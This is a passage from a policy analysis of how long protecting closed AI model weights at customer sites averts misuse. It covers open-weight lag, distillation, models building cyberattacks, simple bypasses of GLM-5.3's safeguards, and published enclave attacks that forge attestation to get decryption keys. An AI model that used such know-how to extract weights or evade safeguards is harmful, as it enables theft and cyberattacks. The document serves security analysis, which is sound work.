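The lag shows no clear trend. AISI's figure for hacking has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch's figure for general ability has grown slightly. A later AISI test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the lag in hacking has stayed about the same. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

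The measured lag depends on the choice of test as much as on the date. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A developer can train on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI saw a similar difference. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private. The true lag may therefore be nearer the upper end of the range.

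Models with similar average scores can also differ widely in one dangerous skill. In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had come so close to the best closed ones that restricting a single closed model no longer made much difference. A month later, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious result is an attack that lets the attacker run any code. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

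Uren was slightly early. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then ran ExploitBench ten times. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. The open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview in this skill about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

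An equally capable open-weight model replaces a stolen one only if attackers can use it for attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards and succeeded 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also found that in ExploitBench tests the previous version, GLM-5.2, never refused to build an attack.

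The largest open-weight models still need expensive servers. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. Smaller models reach similar ability later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of its page on Longterm Wiki. Epoch warned that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the practical lag may be longer. The finding also predates the sharp rise in hacking ability in spring 2026, and is weak evidence about when a gaming computer will match Mythos Preview. Once one does, governments will have little chance of controlling that level of hacking ability through data centres.

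### What distillation contributes to the short lag

A competitor can learn from a closed model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026).

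Sources disagree about how much distillation shortens the lag. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

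Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results at building attacks. This is plausible, because a distilled model can learn only from the answers it gets, and developers of closed models block many requests for attacks. A thief with the weights can remove those refusals. Stolen weights may therefore give a competitor more of the most dangerous skills than distillation does.

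A developer that stopped distillation would probably keep its lead for longer, but a theft would then matter for longer too. If the lag grew from 26 weeks to 52, twelve weeks of protection would cover 23 per cent of the lag instead of 46. On-premises customers are especially hard to stop from distilling a model, because they can query it as often as their hardware allows, and the developer never sees the queries if the installation has no outside connection.

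### How an old model improves after release

A thief can improve a stolen model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collected early evidence on cheap ways to do this, such as giving a model tools or having it produce several answers and choose the best. Most of the techniques improved results as much as a more than fivefold increase in the computing power used for training would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training.

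Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an improvement equivalent to using five times the computing power is worth about 11 months of progress. This conversion is rough, because the techniques behind the improvement also account for part of the yearly progress, but it suggests that a thief could offset much of a year's progress in newer models without training a new one.

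Two open-weight models improved at hacking by much more than that in 2026. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to the training that followed, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That training included practice at finding security flaws in controlled environments. In a test of 100 tasks that required taking over open-source programs, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none. GLM-5.3, announced two months later, succeeded at 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Mythos Preview.

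Moonshot also gave Kimi K3 much more training to make Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the success rate on Moonshot's own test of attacks on real software flaws rose from 33.3 to 81 per cent in just over three months. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. A version trained with that material reached 90.5 per cent.

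Companies with skilled staff and a lot of computing power made both improvements. A lone criminal probably could not repeat them on a stolen model, but a rival developer or a government could. But better ways of using a model are available to almost anyone. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla attributes its jump in bug finding partly to more capable models and partly to its own improved techniques for steering and combining them. Once people publish such techniques, a thief can use them too.

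Better tools increase the harm that people can do with an old model, but they don't usually prolong the extra harm due to a theft, because anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model and use the same tools with it.

### Hacking

A stolen model becomes less useful for hacking as software makers fix flaws and their customers install the fixes. Defenders who search their code with a newer model should also find most of the flaws that the stolen one would find.

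Firefox is the most encouraging example. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Browsers still had undiscovered flaws five months later, even though Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had all had access to Mythos Preview for months by then. One of Anthropic's researchers ran GLM-5.3 on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of personal time on it. Vonk reports that the model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

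Attackers can also use security fixes to find vulnerabilities. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the update reaches users, and a model can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent Firefox releases. For about $1,000 of computing power each, it produced working attacks before users had received the fixes.

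Keeping source code secret gives only limited protection. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, which is closed-source, and the model built 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each round of fixes therefore gives old models new targets. The fixes protect people who update immediately, but can make things worse for those who take months.

Many organisations do take months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, is more hopeful. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and he expects a defence that stops one attack to stop millions more. Both may be right, since a defence spreads quickly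 only among organisations with the staff to install it.

Nobody has measured how fast a hacking model becomes less useful to attackers, but repairs during Project Glasswing give a rough estimate for open-source software. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the reported flaws about 30 weeks after the project began. At that pace, a model as skilled as the one used in the project would lose half its usefulness to attackers in about three years. The real decline should be faster, especially for a browser with a large security team and automatic updates.

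Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open-weight models. The lack of reports is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but a month is short, and victims often can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used.

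### Biology

Biological defences improve much more slowly than software defences. Mozilla can send a fix to 200 million people within days, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly. An old model's guidance on making a known pathogen therefore stays useful to an attacker until governments and companies have better vaccines, stockpiles or controls on the necessary materials, which could take many years.

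Models already have much of the relevant knowledge. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Good advice is not enough to produce a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The main uncertainty about this kind of misuse is how far a model's advice can make up for a lack of practical skill.

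Even so, the extra harm from a theft may be short-lived, because open-weight models are closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking. In CAISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 93, a difference within the margin of error. On harder, olympiad-style science problems, the scores were 75 and 83. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, they were 21 and 57. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

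These are poor substitutes for a direct measurement. Science questions don't test whether a model can help a novice at the laboratory bench, and the first test is too easy to distinguish current models well. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. Developers of open-weight models might also remove dangerous biology material from their training data, as Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks. If that worked better than it did for hacking, a stolen closed model could stay uniquely dangerous long after open-weight models had matched its other abilities.

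Some misuse doesn't require an advanced model. Open-weight models have been able to write convincing fraudulent emails for years, so stealing a better model for that purpose would add little harm, no matter how soon the theft happened.

### How much harm a twelve-week delay averts

Twelve weeks without a crack are enough to save most of a game's revenue. To see what the same delay does for a model, let *m*(*t*) be the harm that attackers with a copy would do in week *t* after release. For rare catastrophes, *m*(*t*) can stand for the chance of one in that week, multiplied by the damage. Protection that fails completely after *T* weeks averts this share of the harm:

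share averted = (harm from week 0 to week *T*) ÷ (harm from week 0 onwards)

The table applies this to four patterns of harm and shows how long protection would have to last for each to be as effective as twelve weeks of protection is for a game.

| Pattern of harm | Share averted by 12 weeks | Protection needed to avert 94 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as game sales do (*τ* = 4.3 weeks) | 94% | 12 weeks |
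| Steady until an equal open-weight model appears after 26 weeks | 46% | about 24 weeks |
| Halves every year | 15% | about 4 years |
| Steady for ten years | 2% | about 9.4 years |

No kind of misuse seems to follow the pattern of game sales. A collection of ready-made attacks comes closest, because it loses value as software makers fix the flaws they exploit. But a thief who has the model can use it to build new attacks.

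The second pattern has the best evidence, and describes the extra harm from the theft of a hacking model. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimates, twelve weeks of protection would avert 39 to 69 per cent of that harm. Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months gives 39 to 46 per cent. The same pattern probably applies to biology, but with a less certain end date. These figures count the lag from the model's first release. If the developer waits ten weeks before installing the model on customers' premises, only 16 weeks of a six-month lag remain, and twelve weeks of protection cover three quarters of them.

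The misuse value of a hacking model might halve each year as vulnerabilities are repaired. This rate is a guess, somewhere between the quick repairs to Firefox and the slow ones to open-source software. Better tools could slow the decline, or cancel it if new techniques double the model's misuse value each year while repairs halve it.

Steady harm over ten years fits biology best. This judgement is based mainly on how slowly defences develop, because nobody has tracked how useful a model remains for causing biological harm. A theft would add steady harm for ten years only if no equally capable model became available in that time. Such models now become available in less than a year, so nearly every developer would have to withhold them or make them much less useful for biology.

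Once an equally capable open-weight model is released, the theft adds no further harm, but attackers can do the same harm with the open model. Suppose that attackers with either model do one unit of harm every week for ten years, and that the open-weight model appears after 26 weeks. If somebody steals the closed model on the day of its release, the total is 520 units. If the protection holds for twelve weeks, the total is 508, and if it never fails, the total is 494. The twelve-week delay averts 46 per cent of the harm caused by the theft but only 2 per cent of all the harm, and perfect protection would avert only 5 per cent of all the harm.

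The harm would probably also increase after week 26 instead of staying level, because anyone can download a published model.

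## Whether weights in customers' hands can be held as long as a game

These calculations assume twelve weeks of protection. Denuvo has often lasted that long, but it works by obscuring a program's logic, and weights are numbers with no logic to obscure. A developer that installs a closed model in a customer's building relies instead on confidential computing. There is no public record of how long such installations stay secure, so any estimate has to be based on how they work, earlier leaks and attacks on the hardware.

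### How a closed model reaches a customer's building

Google's Gemini is the best-known example of a closed model that runs on customers' premises. Shirodkar describes installations from a single server to hundreds of racks. Fortanix's *Building Confidential Inference Systems* advertises software that would let other developers run their closed models this way.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for such a system. Its central part is an enclave, a section of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. As Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains, an enclave separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it. Installation and start-up go roughly as follows:

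1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. The developer copies the encrypted weights to the customer's machine. Ordinary disks can hold them, because they are useless without the key.
3. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in the enclave.
4. The program in the enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. This step is called attestation.
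5. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If both are right, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it.
6. The enclave opens this message with its private key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip, which runs the model.

If a customer alters the program so that it also writes the decrypted weights to disk, its fingerprint no longer matches and the key server withholds the key. The developer has to check the AI chip as well as the processor, and Intel (2026) describes a service that checks both together.

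The weights have to be readable somewhere in the machine, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models. The design keeps the weights readable only inside the enclave and the AI chip.

An installation with no outside connection can't contact a remote key server each time it starts, so the key server has to be on the customer's premises or run inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if someone other than the developer controls the key server and only software rules protect it, they can decrypt the weights. Running the server inside the enclave avoids this problem, but then only the enclave protects the key and the weights.

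By April 2026, Google had a version of Gemini that fits on one disconnected server. According to *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, the model disappears when the machine loses power. If the machine detects a breach of its confidential computing, it shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back to a supplier. The shutdown helps only against attacks that the machine can detect, and it might not detect a device that eavesdrops on its memory.

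### What changes when the product is data

Denuvo's methods work because a cracker has to understand and repair the game's own code. Running a model takes little code, since the program in the enclave loads the weights and does arithmetic with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties inspect that program's source code, and they warn against hiding any secret in it because a customer could find the secret by reverse-engineering the program. A thief therefore needs either the key or the decrypted weights, and has no obfuscated code to decipher.

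A game crack can also be partial, like the early one for *Dragon Age: Inquisition* that worked on only some computers. But a thief who copies the weights correctly has the whole product, which runs on any suitable machine. One successful theft is enough, since customers normally receive the same weights.

The developer's main advantage over a game publisher is that it knows its customers. Suppose a game has 1.5 million buyers, and one in every 100,000 people with a copy is able and willing to break the protection, which makes 15 crackers. If a model has 100 on-premises customers, each with 20 people who can touch the machine, the same rate gives a 2 per cent chance that any of them is able and willing to break its protection. The developer can also vet customers, inspect their buildings and write penalties into the contract. A customer such as a bank has much more to lose by breaking a contract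 than an anonymous cracker does.

But the rate will differ, because a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train attracts attackers who would never bother with a game. A government can bribe one of those 2,000 people, place its own agent among them or order a company in its territory to cooperate, and contract penalties will not deter it.

### Models that were already in other people's hands

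Phone apps provide the largest record of what happens to models on customers' devices. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran their own models, for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. In 41 per cent of these, the models were not encrypted, so anyone could copy them from the installation file.

The researchers then tried to extract encrypted models from 82 apps. They started the feature that used the model in 29 of them, and in 18 of those they found the decrypted model in the phone's memory. They used simple methods to find out what a moderately skilled person could do. One app had encrypted its models twice, which made no difference because it had to remove both layers before using them. Many app makers license the same models, so the 18 extractions affected 347 apps.

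Sun and colleagues contacted 12 large companies and heard back from five. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for better hardware. Phone processors already had secure areas, but these could not easily use the graphics chip, which more than half of the apps used to speed up their models. According to Unmitigated Risk, servers gained comparable protection in 2023, when Nvidia shipped the H100, an AI chip with confidential computing.

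The record of the phone models shows that encrypting a file on disk barely delays someone who can watch the program use it. We can't use that record to predict how long a modern enclave will hold, because the models were tiny, with the largest about 20 megabytes, and no enclave protected them.

The two large language models that RAND cites as leaks were leaked without anyone breaking technical protection. Meta had shared one of them, LLaMA, only with approved researchers before it leaked in 2023. The company asked websites to remove copies, but others kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running versions on laptops. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

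In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a compressed copy of a model that the customer had early access to. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days. He said the model was old and the copy was watermarked. He suggested that the poster might credit Mistral, rather than demanding the copy's removal. Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, the following month.

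Both developers soon had a better model, which fits the case for delay. Neither leak is known to have led to a catastrophe, but both models were far weaker than those of 2026. The Mistral leak more closely resembles an on-premises sale, because the customer was known and had an agreement with the developer, yet an employee still leaked the model. An enclave would probably have prevented that leak, since the employee would have had no readable weights to post. A watermark, like Denuvo's TraceMark, can help identify the source of a leak but can't undo it.

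### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the enclaves in server processors. Each puts a small device between the processor and its memory, where it can watch or alter the encrypted traffic. KU Leuven reported that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham built the device for one attack, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published a related attack, WireTap. Both attacks worked on an older kind of memory. Keysight (2025) put the cost of the devices at $50 to $1,000.

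The WireTap team's next attack, TEE.fail, extends its work to the memory in the newest servers and costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The attacker needs to open the machine and control its operating system, and a customer who owns the machine may be able to do both. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase and that the attack takes about three minutes.

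The attacks exploit a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. Encrypting the same data with the same key always gives the same result, so an observer can learn from repetitions. Intel's first enclaves used stronger encryption without this weakness, but they protected at most 256 megabytes, and the method would slow down a server with terabytes of memory. Intel had put those enclaves in home computers to stop owners from copying material such as high-definition films. The technology that now guards model weights therefore began partly as copy protection, and Intel later dropped it from its consumer chips, as Unmitigated Risk notes.

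The most serious result for model weights is that TEE.fail can extract the secret that the hardware uses to sign its attestation. Anyone with that secret can make an ordinary machine pass for a secure one. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could run AI software without any enclave and still pass Nvidia's checks. A key server that relied only on such a check could send the key to an insecure machine, and the thief would not need to break into the AI chip.

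Nvidia's chips are exposed to this weakness because, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains, they can't provide confidential computing without the processor's enclave. The targets Goodin names are two blockchain services and a tool for building confidential applications. Google's appliance is not among them, and it may have further defences.

The chipmakers did not promise to close the gap. Intel repeats in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope, and it told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to costs. AMD says in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with checks such as Intel's, reduce the risk.

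These replies are reasonable for a cloud company's data centre, where guards keep strangers away from the machines and the operator has a reputation to protect. On a customer's premises, physical access is controlled by the customer, the party that the enclave is supposed to keep out.

Goodin criticises many companies, including Anthropic, for obscuring this limit. He quotes Anthropic as describing an enclave with protections against physical attacks. Those words appear in *Confidential Inference Systems*, but there they describe something RAND requires for the most dangerous models. Elsewhere, Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks.

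Some attacks don't require opening the machine. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a flaw in AMD's enclaves that let anyone who controlled a machine's start-up software read protected memory and forge attestations. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights from patterns in encrypted data.

None of the researchers measured a time to crack, and a three-minute demonstration leaves out the months they spent preparing. But anyone who repeats a published attack can skip most of that work. A developer that relies on standard enclaves should therefore not count on twelve weeks of protection against a skilled customer who is determined to cheat. If the customer installs updates promptly, the same enclaves may hold for years against its ordinary staff or hackers who can reach the machine only over a network.

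### RAND's security levels and the customer's site

RAND defines five security levels for model weights according to which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions such as multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, a managed store for keys |
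| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Regular searches for unauthorised devices, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

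RAND designed these levels for AI developers, which want to protect their own weights. At a customer's site, the level depends on whether the customer also wants to protect the weights. An honest bank can guard its server room, log visitors and search for hidden devices, so it might reach SL3. An intelligence service might guard the machine better than the developer could. Disconnecting the machine from outside networks also removes the route most hackers use.

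If the customer is the thief, the developer can rely only on the hardware and whatever inspections the contract allows. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires enclaves that resist physical attack for SL4 and SL5. Makers of standard enclaves don't promise this, so a site that uses only standard hardware can't reach SL4 against its own operator. It may not even reach SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders, because the customer's technicians are insiders with unlimited time at the machine.

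In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Their draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The standard would keep the weights in disconnected facilities based on US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Some government customers already have such rooms, but a hospital would have to build one.

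The draft also calls for AI chips that can protect their own memory without trusting the processor. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on which Google offers Gemini, can't yet do this. They consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, promising because it doesn't require the developer to trust the processor.

Another measure limits how fast data can leave the protected area. At 200 kilobytes per second, a connection could send 1,000 users more text than they can read, but moving two terabytes of weights through it would take about 116 days. Some of the experts RAND interviewed called such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A limit on the network would not slow a customer who opens the machine.

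Every on-premises sale also gives thieves another place to steal the model from. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of closely watched systems. If each site has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing the weights, and the sites fail independently, 50 sites have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one loss in a year. A class break would make several losses likely at once. A careful thief will also look for the weakest site, as pirates did when they took *Rage 2* from the shop that sold it without Denuvo.

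### What new keys and chips can protect

Like Denuvo, the makers of enclaves repair their products after a break. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates for the 2026 flaw, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates from December 2025 for an attack that requires physical access. AMD issued the December updates even though it considers such attacks out of scope, so a company may provide protection that it refuses to promise.

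Repairs protect a model only if they arrive before a thief has both the encrypted weights and the key. Suppose a technician copies the encrypted weights from a customer's disk in January and obtains the key in March. In June, the developer discovers the flaw and encrypts the weights again with a new key. The file on the customer's disk is now safe from anyone who has only the old key, but the technician can still use that key to decrypt his January copy. If he has already decrypted it, he can use the weights without any key.

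The new key does help if the technician had not obtained the old one by June. If the developer then destroys every copy of the old key, the technician's file should stay unreadable unless somebody breaks the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who steal encrypted weights and wait for a chance to decrypt them, a method known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

The key server also has to stop accepting old software. Otherwise a thief could run a retired version of the enclave program with a known flaw, pass attestation without forging anything, and receive the key. A connected site can start rejecting the flawed version at once, but a disconnected site that runs its own key server may keep accepting it until somebody visits or the machine next connects.

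Hardware takes much longer to replace. Thiergart and colleagues expect security features in AI chips to take years to develop. If a developer releases a model every five months and a corrected chip takes two years to arrive, the developer will release four or five models in the meantime. It can install those models on the flawed machines, or keep them off customers' premises and lose the sales.

A developer can also shorten the time each customer holds a model. Whereas a game publisher removes the protection after a few months, a developer could remove the model itself when the contract ends, by erasing it or taking back the machine. This would give intruders less time to break into an honest customer's systems, but a customer who had already extracted the weights would keep them.

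New protection preserves sales of the next model, as it does for the next game, but it doesn't prevent misuse of a model that someone has already stolen.
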